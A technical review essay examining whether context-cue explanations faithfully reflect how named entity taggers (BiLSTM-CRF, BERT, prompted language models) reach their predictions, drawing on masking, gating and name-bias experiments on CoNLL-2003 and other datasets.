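# Whether context cues faithfully explain named entity recognition predictions

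## Entity tagging, context cues and what a faithful explanation is

Named entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the names in a text and giving each one a type, such as person, organisation or location. Search engines, question-answering systems and programs that build databases from documents use it as an early step. NER models, called taggers, are now mostly neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's parameters why it labels one word as an organisation and leaves the next unlabelled. Interpretability researchers try to explain these predictions, often by citing a few nearby words. For example, if a tagger marks "Acme" as an organisation in "The CEO of Acme resigned", the explanation might be the words "the CEO of". That explanation would seem sensible even if the tagger had ignored those words.

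### Tags, datasets and scores

In "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", the example that Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, use to define the task, "U.N." is an organisation, "Ekeus" a person and "Baghdad" a location. Names can run over several words, so taggers usually label every word instead of every name. In the common BIO scheme, B- marks the first word of a name, I- marks any later word of the same name, and O marks a word outside all names. Huang, Xu and Yu (2015), in *Bidirectional LSTM-CRF Models for Sequence Tagging*, give this sentence:

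| EU | rejects | German | call | to | boycott | British | lamb | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ORG | O | B-MISC | O | O | O | B-MISC | O | O |

In a two-word name, the second word takes the I- tag, so "Mark Watney visited Mars" is tagged B-PER, I-PER, O, B-LOC. The original CoNLL-2003 files instead use B- only where two names of the same type are adjacent, and the IO scheme drops B- altogether.

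The sentence about the EU uses the four entity types of CoNLL-2003, the standard English news benchmark: person, organisation, location and miscellaneous, which includes adjectives like "Italian" and events like the "1000 Lakes Rally". Its English part consists of Reuters stories from 1996, with about 15,000 training sentences. OntoNotes 5.0 is larger and has 18 types. MUC-6 comes from the Message Understanding Conferences, an earlier series of competitions whose annotation rules the CoNLL annotators mostly followed. Biomedical work often uses BC5CDR, the corpus of the BioCreative V challenge on chemicals and diseases. It contains 1,500 PubMed abstracts with 4,409 chemical and 5,818 disease annotations, according to *CD-REST*, which describes one competing system. Two people annotated the corpus independently. *A knowledge-poor approach to chemical-disease relation extraction* reports that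 they agreed on 96% of chemicals and 89% of diseases in the test set, so the reference labels themselves are somewhat uncertain.

The usual accuracy score is F1. Precision is the share of the tagger's names that are correct, recall is the share of the true names that the tagger found, and F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. CoNLL-2003 counts a name as correct only if it matches exactly, so marking only "Watney" in "Mark Watney" counts as both a missed name and a false one. Some studies compute F1 word by word instead, which gives partial credit, so their scores are not directly comparable with exact-match scores. Neither version of F1 measures how the tagger arrived at its tags.

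### Three kinds of tagger

The oldest design still relevant here is the BiLSTM-CRF, which Huang and colleagues were the first to apply to the standard tagging benchmarks. In the version described in *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition* (Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2016), each word becomes a vector, made partly from a table of word vectors and partly from the word's letters. A recurrent network (an LSTM) processes the sentence from left to right, keeping a memory of earlier words, and a second one processes it from right to left. Their joined outputs represent each word together with its context on both sides. Another layer converts this into a score for every possible tag.

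Picking the best tag for each word separately can produce nonsense, such as I-PER straight after B-LOC: a person's name cannot continue a place's name. The conditional random field (CRF) on top therefore scores whole sequences of tags. For a sentence of $n$ words, a sequence of tags $t_1,\dots,t_n$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(t)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}E_k(t_k)+\sum_{k=0}^{n}F(t_k,t_{k+1})$$

Here $E_k(a)$ is the network's score for tag $a$ on word $k$, and $F(a,b)$ is a learned score for tag $b$ directly following tag $a$. The extra tags $t_0$ and $t_{n+1}$ mark the start and end of the sentence. Exponentiating a sequence's score and dividing by the sum of the exponentiated scores of all possible sequences gives its probability. In Huang and colleagues' tests on CoNLL-2003, adding the CRF raised F1 from 85.2 to 88.8. The CRF also makes a tag harder to explain, because a context word can change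 a name's tag indirectly by changing a neighboring tag.

A fine-tuned encoder uses no recurrent networks. BERT, the best-known encoder, first learns from unlabelled text by predicting masked words from the words on both sides. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) then added a small classifier on top and trained the whole network further on CoNLL-2003. BERT splits words into pieces, and the classifier chooses each word's tag from the vector of its first piece. Without a CRF, the smaller model reached an F1 of 92.4 and the larger 92.8. Each word has its own probability for each tag, which is convenient for explanation methods. It is less convenient that every layer mixes information from the surrounding words into each word's vector.

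The newest kind of tagger is a language model that is given the entity types and a sentence in a prompt and writes out the names as text. Brinner, Cimiano and colleagues (2026), in *NER-D*, ran four models this way on German datasets, asking for a JSON object (a structured list) with the names sorted by type. With no worked examples in the prompt ("zero-shot"), average exact-match F1 was between 0.43 and 0.51. Five examples raised one model, Qwen 3.5 9B, from 0.48 to 0.54. Fine-tuning helped far more. On the Wikipedia-based NoSta-D dataset, the same model scored 0.58 zero-shot, 0.63 with five examples and 0.88 after fine-tuning.

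Other comparisons also found that fine-tuned BERT models outperform prompted language models. In *BERT-based Models vs. Large Language Models for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (2026), a fine-tuned BERT-type model for Marathi scored 0.91, while the best prompted model scored about 0.70. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), BERT scored 0.84 against 0.34 for prompting, though all eight language models with at least 13 billion parameters overtook BERT once they were fine-tuned too. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) got 93.9 on CoNLL-2003 from a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. People might still reasonably deploy small trained taggers, so findings about how they work remain relevant.

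If a generated answer only lists names under each type, it is also unclear which occurrence of a name an entry refers to. Zhan and colleagues show a biomedical sentence in which the protein "PU.1" occurs twice. The two occurrences have different contexts, so an explanation based on context has to specify which one it explains. Formats that put brackets or markup around the names in the original sentence avoid this problem.

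### Name evidence and context cues

Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, ask how a tagger might identify a person in the sentence "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917". "Nicholas" is a common first name, and a capitalised word ending in "-ov" after it is probably a Slavic surname. Even without the name, "abdicated the throne" indicates a person, because only people abdicate thrones. The first two clues are name evidence, information in the words of the entity itself. The verb phrase is a context cue, a word or phrase outside the entity that points to its type. The distinction goes back to McDonald (1993), in *Internal and External Evidence*, which called name evidence internal and context cues external.

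Some contexts appear to determine an entity's type whatever the name is. Agarwal and colleagues hold that this is true of "My name is X" for persons, "The flight to X leaves in two hours" for locations and "The CEO of X resigned" for organisations. Their claim is about English and what a competent reader can infer, so it does not show whether a given tagger makes the same inference.

Name evidence and context evidence are harder to separate inside a model than in the text. Lample and colleagues want their tagger to combine spelling with what they call distributional evidence, meaning where a word tends to occur in a large corpus. This evidence comes from contexts in other texts, which training has already encoded in the word's vector before the tagger processes the sentence. Agarwal and colleagues cite an older result by Collobert and colleagues, in which the nearest neighbours of "france"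 in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and Reuters text are "austria", "belgium", "germany" and "italy". A tagger trained on examples where one of these names is labelled as a location is more likely to label the others correctly, even if they never occurred in its labelled data. When the aim is to explain one tag in one sentence, both spelling and distributional evidence count as name evidence.

A model can also rely on the name when the context should decide the label. In the phrase "Permian cash prices", the CoNLL-2003 annotators marked "Permian" as miscellaneous because it works as an adjective there, but the fine-tuned language model in Zhan and colleagues' error analysis marked it as a location. Zhan and colleagues attribute the error to an association between "Permian" and a region that the model learned in pre-training. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it on the sentence.

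### Faithfulness and plausibility

The vocabulary for judging explanations comes largely from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who believes such an explanation of a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend.

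Two of their rules apply directly to context cues. Faithfulness should be measured without human judgement, because people who could tell what the model had done would not need the explanation. It should also be measured without reference to correct answers, because an explanation method ought to work on wrong predictions as well as right ones, and scoring it against what the model should have done shifts the evaluation back towards plausibility. By these rules, high agreement between extracted cues and cues that people marked is evidence only of plausibility.

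They support this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions with these highlights because highlighted punctuation warns them of a bad prediction. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the model made its prediction, so an explanation's usefulness does not establish that it is faithful.

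Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and one can always find an input for which it doesn't match the computation. They leave the exact measure of faithfulness to others.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), from the company Guide Labs, proposed a stricter definition in August 2026. Faithfulness is relative to a stated set of interventions, such as replacing a word with a mask, and a stated tolerance, and it has two conditions. Agreement requires the scores that an explanation gives to parts of the input to predict the effects of the interventions. If $\hat{\Delta}$ is the change in the model's output that the scores imply and $\Delta$ is the actual change, then $|\Delta-\hat{\Delta}|$ must not exceed the tolerance.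 Validity requires the model's training to have prepared it for the altered inputs.

A set of word scores can be faithful for one family of interventions and unfaithful for another. As a made-up example, suppose that in "The CEO of Acme told shareholders", removing either "CEO" or "shareholders" lowers the organisation score by 0.2, but removing both lowers it by 3 because either word alone is enough to keep the score high. An explanation that gives each word a score of 0.2 is exactly right for single removals, but adding those scores predicts a drop of only 0.4 for the double removal. A statement that a cue explains a tag is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which interventions it covers.

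Validity is the difficult condition for ordinary taggers to meet. During training, Lample and colleagues replaced words that occurred only once with an "unknown word" vector half of the time, so their tagger was trained with that vector in place of rare words but never in place of "the" or "of". BERT's pretraining includes masked words, but standard fine-tuning for NER uses whole sentences. If a tag changes after someone masks "the CEO of", the reason may be the missing cue, or it may be that the sentence no longer resembles anything in the tagger's training.

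It matters that Guide Labs wrote this definition alongside Steerling-8B, a language model it had built to meet that definition. In any case, validity is better treated as a condition on evidence than as part of the definition of faithfulness, because a tagger may well have depended on "the CEO of" even if its training left no clear way to show this.

### Why a correct tag and a sensible cue are not enough

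Suppose a tagger marks "Google" as an organisation in "The CEO of Google resigned", and the explanation highlights "the CEO of". The tag is correct, and any reader would accept the cue. But "Google" very likely appeared in the tagger's training data, or has a vector close to those of other companies, so the tagger might have given the same tag in "I walked past Google". The explanation would then highlight good evidence for the tag that the tagger did not use.

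Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied the same gap in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and cite them. A model can answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct and looks identical to one the model actually used. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this way. They require a faithful citation both to support the statement and to have causally affected it. A context cue must meet the same two conditions to be a faithful explanation, and reading the sentence can establish only the first.

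Zhan and colleagues tested language-model taggers for memorisation by replacing the labels with arbitrary letters and fine-tuning the models on the result. Average F1 changed by at most 0.17 points. They conclude that the models do not rely on memorised pairs of names and labels. That may be so, but the test does not show whether the models use context. A model that stored Baghdad as a city during pre-training can learn from the fine-tuning examples to write "C" for cities without using the rest of the sentence.

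Much of the confusion about context cues comes from running three questions together:

1. Does this context suffice for a person to infer the type, with the name hidden?
2. Does it suffice for the model, with the name hidden?
3. Did the model use it here, with the name in plain view?

When given only the context, people and models don't always succeed on the same sentences. Agarwal and colleagues took sentences on which a context-only tagger had failed and showed them to annotators with the name hidden. The annotators mostly failed too, but they got some right. In other cases, context-only taggers were correct where people could not tell. A model may therefore use a cue that means nothing to a reader, and may make no use of one that seems obvious.

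The words that suffice for a model's prediction can also differ from the words it used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examine classifiers built in two parts, where a selector picks out some words and a predictor decides from those words alone. The highlighted words therefore suffice by construction. Yet in their imagined film review, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short", the selector could reach a verdict because of "Iran" and pass on only "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same verdict. The highlight would then omit the word that drove the decision. They also tried to predict the labels from the positions of the highlighted words alone. On IMDB film reviews, with two possible labels, this succeeded 69% of the time for one such system, against 50% by chance. They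 note that this doesn't prove that the predictor exploits the positions, only that nothing prevents it.

Testing whether a tagger used a cue requires changing the cue, keeping the name the same and comparing the outputs. An unchanged tag is only weak evidence that the tagger did not use the cue. In a sentence containing "Google", the name may be enough to keep the tag the same after the cue is removed, even if both contributed to the original score. The tag's probability is a better measure because it can fall even when the tag does not change.

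## How much taggers rely on the name and how much on its context

A context cue can explain a tag only if the tagger uses context. One way to estimate how much it does is to hide either the name or its context and score the tagger on what remains. Agarwal and colleagues ran a detailed version of this experiment on BiLSTM-CRF taggers and on BERT, the standard designs of 2015 to 2020. They concluded that such systems learn "Word types, mostly." Their results support this fairly well for the BiLSTM on news text but less well for BERT, and some figures in their appendix suggest that context matters more for choosing an entity type than their conclusion implies.

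### Taggers that see only the word or only its context

The simplest tagger in the comparison is a lookup table. It gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data, and gives O to new words and to ties. The next simplest is a logistic regression whose only input is the word's vector from a published set of GloVe vectors trained on web text. It can therefore tag some names that are missing from the training data. Neither tagger uses the rest of the sentence.

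The context-only BiLSTM-CRF has the opposite restriction and represents each word using only the words around it. A standard BiLSTM represents word $i$ by the outputs of its two recurrent networks at word $i$. The context-only version instead uses the left-to-right network's output at word $i-1$ and the right-to-left network's output at word $i+1$, before either network has processed word $i$. Of two further versions, one uses only the text before the word and the other uses only the text after it.

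BERT mixes information from different words in every layer, so Agarwal and colleagues could not separate word and context inside it. They fine-tuned BERT on isolated words to make a word-only tagger. To get context-only scores, they took the ordinary fine-tuned BERT and replaced each word in the test data, one at a time, with a reserved vocabulary entry that has no meaning.

They trained on CoNLL-2003 and tested on its test set and on WikiGold, a set of tagged Wikipedia text. They also trained and tested on MUC-6. They computed F1 word by word:

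| Tagger | CoNLL-2003 | MUC-6 | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 67.7 | 65.2 | 39.8 |
| Logistic regression on the word's vector | 77.2 | 73.4 | 53.4 |
| BiLSTM-CRF, text before the word only | 50.8 | 64.7 | 28.4 |
| BiLSTM-CRF, text after the word only | 56.6 | 59.2 | 29.6 |
| BiLSTM-CRF, context on both sides | 59.8 | 61.1 | 30.2 |
| BiLSTM-CRF, full | 91.0 | 90.9 | 63.6 |
| BERT, word only | 80.3 | 76.5 | 58.0 |
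| BERT, context only | 51.6 | 73.5 | 52.2 |
| BERT, full | 92.5 | 96.7 | 75.2 |

On CoNLL-2003, the lookup table beats the context-only BiLSTM by eight points, although it can't tag any name that is missing from the training data. This limitation is less severe than it sounds because 64.6% of the entity words in the test set also occur in the training set. On WikiGold, 41.6% do, and the lookup table's F1 falls to 39.8.

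Context still contributes a good deal. Agarwal and colleagues also tested a CRF that uses word vectors and neighbouring tags but no recurrent networks. With vectors fine-tuned on the task, it scored 79.0 on CoNLL-2003, 12 points below the full BiLSTM-CRF. On all three datasets, the BiLSTM-CRF beat the best tagger without sentence context by 10 to 12 points.

Word-only BERT beats context-only BERT by 29 points on CoNLL-2003, but by only 6 on Wikipedia and 3 on MUC-6. Context-only BERT beats the lookup table on Wikipedia and MUC-6.

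The two context-only designs measure different things. The context-only BiLSTM is a separate network, trained without seeing the word it has to tag. Its score indicates how much a network of that design can learn from context, but a full BiLSTM might use context less because it also sees the name. Context-only BERT has the same parameters as full BERT, so its score is a closer measure of how the deployed tagger uses context. However, BERT was not fine-tuned on sentences containing the meaningless symbol, so these inputs differ from its fine-tuning data.

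### Finding a name and choosing its type

For each word, a tagger has to settle whether the word belongs to a name and, if it does, what type the name has. A cue like "the CEO of" matters mainly for the type. F1 combines the two decisions, but the appendix of Agarwal and colleagues also gives scores that count any entity tag on an entity word as correct, whatever its type. Context-only BERT's recall on CoNLL-2003 is 74.7% by this looser standard and 64.1% when the type must be right as well. Of the entity words it found, it therefore gave 64.1/74.7, or 86%, the right type. The same division for the other taggers gives:

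| Right type, among entity words found | CoNLL-2003 | MUC-6 | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the word's vector | 86% | 86% | 65% |
| BiLSTM-CRF, context on both sides | 90% | 92% | 79% |
| BERT, word only | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| BERT, context only | 86% | 97% | 83% |
| BERT, full | 95% | 99% | 85% |

By this measure, each context-only tagger does better than its word-only counterpart on every dataset. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since each tagger found a different set of words. The context-only BiLSTM found only 27% of the entity words on Wikipedia, and those may have been the ones in the most informative contexts. That objection does not apply to BERT on Wikipedia, where the context-only version found 91.5% of the entity words and the word-only version found 82.8%.

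Context-only BERT has a low F1 on Wikipedia because more than half of the words it marked as entities were ordinary words. BERT may have learned in fine-tuning that unfamiliar words are often names, so it mistook the meaningless symbol that replaced a word like "supported" for a rare name. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, masking accounts for part of the apparent weakness of context.

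So these taggers rely on the word itself mainly to detect names. There is much less evidence that they ignore context when they choose a name's type, and explanations based on context cues are usually about that choice.

### Parts of the name that count as context

Hiding one word at a time leaves the rest of a longer name visible. When Agarwal and colleagues hide "Santa" in a sentence about a deal between the mining companies Newmont and Santa Fe, the tagger can still use "Fe". When they hide "Institute" in "Yangon Institute of Technology", it can still use "Yangon" and "of Technology". The context-only BiLSTM has the same problem because its networks skip only the current word. The definition used for context cues counts those other words as name evidence, so the "context-only" scores for multi-word names overstate what the surrounding text contributes. The published results do not separate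 one-word names from longer ones, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The remaining words can matter a lot. Yang, Wu and Zhao (2023), in *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT, on English OntoNotes and on MSRA, a Chinese news dataset with three entity types. For each name, they recorded the probability $p_t$ of the type $t$ to which the model gave the highest probability. They then masked the name's first word and, separately, its last word, and recorded the new probabilities $p'_t$ and $p''_t$. They measured the model's dependence on the name's boundary by averaging the drops $p_t-p'_t$ and $p_t-p''_t$. They did the same for the words inside the name.

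On OntoNotes, masking a boundary word caused a drop of nearly 50%. On MSRA, masking a boundary word caused a drop more than five times as large as masking an inner word did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models memorise boundary patterns and mainly rely on them to extract names.

The drop on OntoNotes is good evidence that the model depends on the name itself, because the probability fell even though the rest of the sentence, including the rest of any longer name, was still available. The experiment does not establish the memorisation claim, however. Boundary words are often the most informative words in a name, because in English a first name tends to come first and "University" or "Inc" last. A model that had learned general facts about such words would show the same drop. Yang and colleagues also did not mask context words in this experiment, so it does not compare the effect of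 the name with that of its context.

### Reading a gate as a measure of reliance

To see what a tagger uses when it has both kinds of evidence, Agarwal and colleagues built a BiLSTM-CRF that keeps them in separate vectors. Let $x_i$ be the GloVe vector of word $i$. A matrix $W_w$ turns it into a word-only vector, and the outputs of the two recurrent networks at the neighbouring words are joined into a context-only vector:

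$$x_i^w = W_w x_i, \qquad x_i^c = [h^{fw}_{i-1};\, h^{bw}_{i+1}]$$

Two gates then weight these vectors. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates afresh for every word, using learned weights $W^{gw}$ and $W^{gc}$ and the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

$$g_w=\sigma(W^{gw}[x_i^w;x_i^c]), \qquad g_c=\sigma(W^{gc}[x_i^w;x_i^c])$$

The network multiplies each vector by its gate and adds the results:

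$$x_i^{wc}=g_w x_i^w+g_c x_i^c$$

A linear layer turns $x_i^{wc}$ into a score for each tag, and a CRF chooses the sequence. The gates do not have to sum to 1, so the network can let both vectors through or suppress both. Their average values on CoNLL-2003 were:

| | Context gate | Word gate |
|---|---|---|
| Entity words, tagged correctly | 0.906 | 0.831 |
| Entity words, tagged wrongly | 0.906 | 0.651 |
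| Other words, tagged correctly | 0.613 | 0.897 |
| Other words, tagged wrongly | 0.900 | 0.613 |

For entity words, the context gate's average value is the same whether the tag is right or wrong, but the word gate's average is much lower when the tag is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that taggers rely too much on word identity.

But a gate value is not a measure of reliance. If $v_a$ is the linear layer's weight vector for tag $a$, then, apart from any constant, the tag's score is

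$$v_a^\top x_i^{wc}=g_w\,(v_a^\top x_i^w)+g_c\,(v_a^\top x_i^c)$$

The word's contribution to the score is the whole product $g_w(v_a^\top x_i^w)$. Suppose the word gate is 0.65 and $v_a^\top x_i^w$ is 4, while the context gate is 0.9 and $v_a^\top x_i^c$ is 1. The word then adds 2.6 to the score and the context adds 0.9, although the context gate is higher. A network with word vectors twice as long and word gates half as large would give the same tags. The higher context gate on entity words is therefore weak evidence that the tagger relies more on context than on the word.

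Comparing the same gate on right and wrong tags avoids the problem of scale to some extent, but the result has an innocent explanation. The network may lower the word gate when a word is unfamiliar, and unfamiliar words are harder to tag. In that case the errors occur where the tagger relies less on the word and the context fails to make up for it, which is nearly the reverse of relying too much on the word. A better test would keep the word vector fixed, swap in the context vector from another sentence and record how the tag scores change. (Agarwal and colleagues also looked at BERT's attention weights, which they found much harder to interpret.)

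### What people can tell from the same evidence

Some contexts do not reveal a name's type, so it is reasonable for a tagger to rely on the name itself in those cases. To find out how common such contexts are, Agarwal and colleagues showed each sentence, with the target word removed, to three annotators. The annotators chose from person, organisation, location, miscellaneous and not a name. They could choose several options, and the option with the most votes counted as the human answer.

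People were right on 17 of 20 items that the context-only BiLSTM had tagged correctly, and on 47 of 200 items (23.5%) that it had tagged wrongly. Of the other 153, they agreed on a wrong answer for 111 and reached no majority on 42. Some of the wrong answers are reasonable. One sentence describes a brawl between some students' colleagues and "restaurant owners in", followed by the gap. The annotators chose a location, but the missing word was "October".

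People did much better with the word alone. Given the same 200 words without their sentences, they labelled 132 correctly. Many of the remaining disagreements came from the dataset's conventions. CoNLL-2003 often labels a city such as Philadelphia as an organisation because the name refers to its sports team, which an annotator who sees only the word can't know. The comparison between 132 and 47 exaggerates the advantage of names, though, because Agarwal and colleagues had picked examples that a context-only tagger got wrong. A random sample would have included many more sentences like "The CEO of X resigned".

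The one-word gaps also weaken the human results, because they can leave part of the name visible. Agarwal and colleagues print seven examples in which people succeeded and the BiLSTM failed, and five of them are missing only one word of a longer name: "Gulf ___ Mexico", "Sangetsu Co ___", "Yangon ___ of Technology", and the names of a bobsledder and a company president. Readers can tell that "Sangetsu Co" continues as a company name without inferring anything from the context. These are selected examples, so they don't establish how many of the 47 are like this.

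Three people, looking at the same sentences as context-only BERT, could name the type for 47 items but not for the other 153. BERT was right on 65.9% of the 47 and 49.3% of the 153. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that BERT's training data contained similar contexts.

### Cues that belong to one corpus

CoNLL-2003 contains many sports results, and in a line such as "France 0 Italy 1" the annotators labelled both countries as organisations because the names stand for teams. Agarwal and colleagues used regular expressions to find such lines and calculated that the lines contain 32.37% of the organisations in the CoNLL-2003 test set and 25.89% of those in the training set. They found no such lines in MUC-6 or the Wikipedia data. In the MUC-6 test set, an honorific or title such as "Mr." or "Chairman" precedes 35.08% of the persons, compared with 2.59% in CoNLL-2003 and 4.65% in the Wikipedia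 data.

These habits fit the differences between the one-sided taggers. On CoNLL-2003, where scores follow team names, the BiLSTM that reads only the text after the word has an F1 of 56.6, compared with 50.8 for the one that reads only the text before it. On MUC-6, where titles precede names, the text before the word gives the better F1, 64.7 compared with 59.2. Giving the tagger both sides on MUC-6 lowers its F1 from 64.7 to 61.1, so more context can hurt a tagger that already has one very reliable cue.

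The digits in a results line may be a faithful cue without being a plausible one. One of the 20 check items reads "___ Vigo 15 5 5 5 17 17 20", apparently a row from a football league table with "Celta" missing. The context-only BiLSTM tagged the gap as part of an organisation, but the annotators decided it was not a name. A reader shown the digits as the explanation for that tag would probably think the explanation method had failed.

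A tagger that learns such cues should do worse on text without them. When Agarwal and colleagues tested the taggers they had trained on CoNLL-2003 on Wikipedia, the context-only BiLSTM lost half of its F1, falling from 59.8 to 30.2, while the logistic regression on single words lost less than a third. BERT's word-only version fell from 80.3 to 58.0, but its context-only version did not fall, scoring 51.6 on CoNLL-2003 and 52.2 on Wikipedia. BERT had learned from large amounts of varied text before it was trained on any sports results, so its knowledge of context is probably more general. Someone who tests a cue only on the corpus that the tagger was trained on cannot tell whether the cue holds in English generally or only in that corpus.

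### How far different taggers use different cues

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how well an "oracle" could do by choosing between taggers for each word. It takes the correct tag if any of the taggers produced it, and otherwise keeps the tag of one default tagger. An oracle over the two one-sided BiLSTMs reaches an F1 of 75.3 on CoNLL-2003 and 85.3 on MUC-6, compared with 59.8 and 61.1 for the BiLSTM that has both sides as input. This oracle also gets 22 of the 47 items that people had solved. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that joining the vectors end to end, as the BiLSTM does, is a poor way to combine evidence.

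That conclusion should be discounted somewhat, because an oracle gets credit whenever either tagger is right, even by a lucky guess. If two taggers were each right half the time and their errors were independent, an oracle would be right 75% of the time, but no real system could match that without some way of knowing which tagger to trust.

The oracles give better evidence of how much two taggers have in common. An oracle combining the context-only BiLSTM with context-only BERT has an F1 of 83.7 on CoNLL-2003, while neither model exceeds 59.8 alone. In samples of 200 words each, BERT was right on 71.5% of the words the BiLSTM got right and 53.2% of the words it got wrong. Whether one model is right is therefore only a weak guide to whether the other is. A cue that the BiLSTM depends on may not help BERT in the same sentence, so reliance on a context cue has to be tested separately for each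 model, even where both give the same tag.

Another oracle, which chooses the better of word-only and context-only BERT for each word, scores 93.7 on MUC-6, but full BERT scores 96.7. Some words must therefore get the right tag only when BERT has the name and the context together, and the credit for those tags can't really be divided between the two. Adding full BERT to the oracle raises its score to 98.5, so full BERT also gets some words wrong that a version with less information gets right. Agarwal and colleagues propose that attention to the current word crowds out useful context in these cases. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

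### Names that point to the wrong type

Hiding the name or the context doesn't show which one a tagger follows when they disagree. In *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) collected natural sentences where the two conflict. In "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture", the name suggests a person, but the context makes clear that it is a place. Ghaddar and colleagues call a tagger's tendency to follow the name in such sentences "name regularity bias".

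The sentences come from Wikipedia articles about things that share a name. A sentence qualified if the widely used Stanford tagger gave the name the wrong type with a confidence above 0.85 and a simple context-only tagger got the type right by a clear margin. The context-only tagger used a language model trained on Wikipedia text in which every name had been replaced with its type, and compared how well "person", "location" and "organisation" fitted in the name's place. A human checker removed 1.3% of the sentences, leaving 5,275. A control set uses the same names in their usual sense, in contexts that give little clue to the type.

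The taggers below all learned from CoNLL-2003, and the scores are F1 for whole names:

| Tagger | CoNLL-2003 test | Misleading names | Control set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-CRF with Flair vectors | 93.0 | 27.6 | 99.6 |
| LSTM-CRF with ELMo vectors | 92.5 | 31.7 | 98.2 |
| LSTM-CRF with BERT vectors | 91.9 | 38.3 | 98.1 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 92.9 | 75.6 | 98.5 |

Flair and ELMo are language models whose word vectors already depend on the sentence, so all four taggers had good access to context. Three of them still followed the name most of the time, while fine-tuned BERT followed the context in about three quarters of the sentences. This result qualifies Agarwal and colleagues' finding that BERT is not always better than a BiLSTM at using context, since BERT is far better when a strong cue is close to the name. The test may slightly overstate how well BERT uses context, because the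 sentences are those that misled the Stanford tagger, and the same names may not mislead other taggers.

Ghaddar and colleagues think the difference comes from BERT's pre-training on masked words, which forced it to use context. When they fine-tuned BERT with all its weights randomized except the input vectors, its score on the misleading names dropped to the level of the LSTM taggers. That supports their explanation, but randomizing the weights also removed whatever else BERT had learned, and its scores on the standard benchmarks fell by 12 to 15%.

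They then added training sentences in which a mask replaced the whole name, so that the tagger had to learn the type from the context. These were copies of sentences where the name had at least three ordinary words before or after it. BERT-large's score on the misleading names rose from 75.6 to 82.9. Adding learned noise to the names' input vectors raised it to 86.1, and combining both methods with freezing the lower half of the network raised it to 89.7. Throughout, F1 on the CoNLL-2003 test set stayed between 92.7 and 92.9.

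A tagger's reliance on context can therefore change a great deal without visibly affecting the usual score. The same holds across designs, since the tagger with Flair vectors has the highest F1 on CoNLL-2003 but the lowest on the misleading names. The method also avoids a weakness of Agarwal and colleagues' masking, because it hides whole names and makes the mask a normal part of the training data.

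### Newer language models

The taggers in those experiments are now several years old. Current language models are trained on far more text, which contains far more names, and they make different kinds of errors. Zhan and colleagues found that 45.5% of a BERT-based tagger's errors on CoNLL-2003 were missed names and 29.0% were wrong types. For a fine-tuned LLaMA3.1-8B, the shares were 13.7% and 38.2%. In "Italy recalled Marcello Cuttitta", the BERT-based tagger missed the player and LLaMA detected him, which Zhan and colleagues attribute to LLaMA's wide knowledge. Their explanation implies that LLaMA relied on the name, but "recalled" is also a reasonable cue for a person, and they did not vary either one to test which mattered.

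Newer models are still sensitive to the form of a name. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) gathered about 12,000 real personal names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They put the names into short passages where each could refer to either a person or the other thing. One example begins "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site". Adomite is a real surname, but popular language models called it a substance, perhaps because many mineral names end in "-ite" and there is a mineral called adamite.

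GPT-5 recognised 97% of common American first names in these passages as names of people, but only 72% of the ambiguous names, and just 12% of those that resembled minerals. GPT-5-mini did better, with 86% overall, and within most model families later versions had higher recall than earlier ones. People also found the task hard, with 204 survey respondents taking the ambiguous names to be people about two thirds of the time. Since the passages fit both readings, the results show that the spelling of a name often determines its label when the context leaves the type open, but not that the models ignored decisive context.

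Context had some influence even there. Pham and colleagues used five passages for each kind of name, and most models classified at least 10% of the ambiguous names differently from one passage to another. Since the name stayed the same, the surrounding words must have caused the difference.

Sentences in which the context should override a name's usual reading remain difficult for taggers. *Padārtha* (2026), a benchmark with fine-grained entity types for classical Sanskrit, has 1,227 test mentions whose correct tag differs from the string's most common tag. Three fine-tuned models, including versions of the language models Gemma and Qwen, gave 27.4% to 32.6% of these mentions a wrong label, at least as often as they gave the right one. Newer and larger pre-trained models still show the bias that Ghaddar and colleagues found, at least in a language with little training data.

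All the models tested on *Padārtha* also found entities from the training data far more often than unseen entities. The gap was widest for the CRF and the fine-tuned models, while Gemini still found 55.6% to 67.2% of the unseen ones. *Padārtha* attributes the wide gaps to heavy reliance on memorisation, which is likely. Gemini's figures are harder to interpret because "unseen" means absent from the benchmark's training data, and the same names or texts may have appeared in Gemini's pre-training data.

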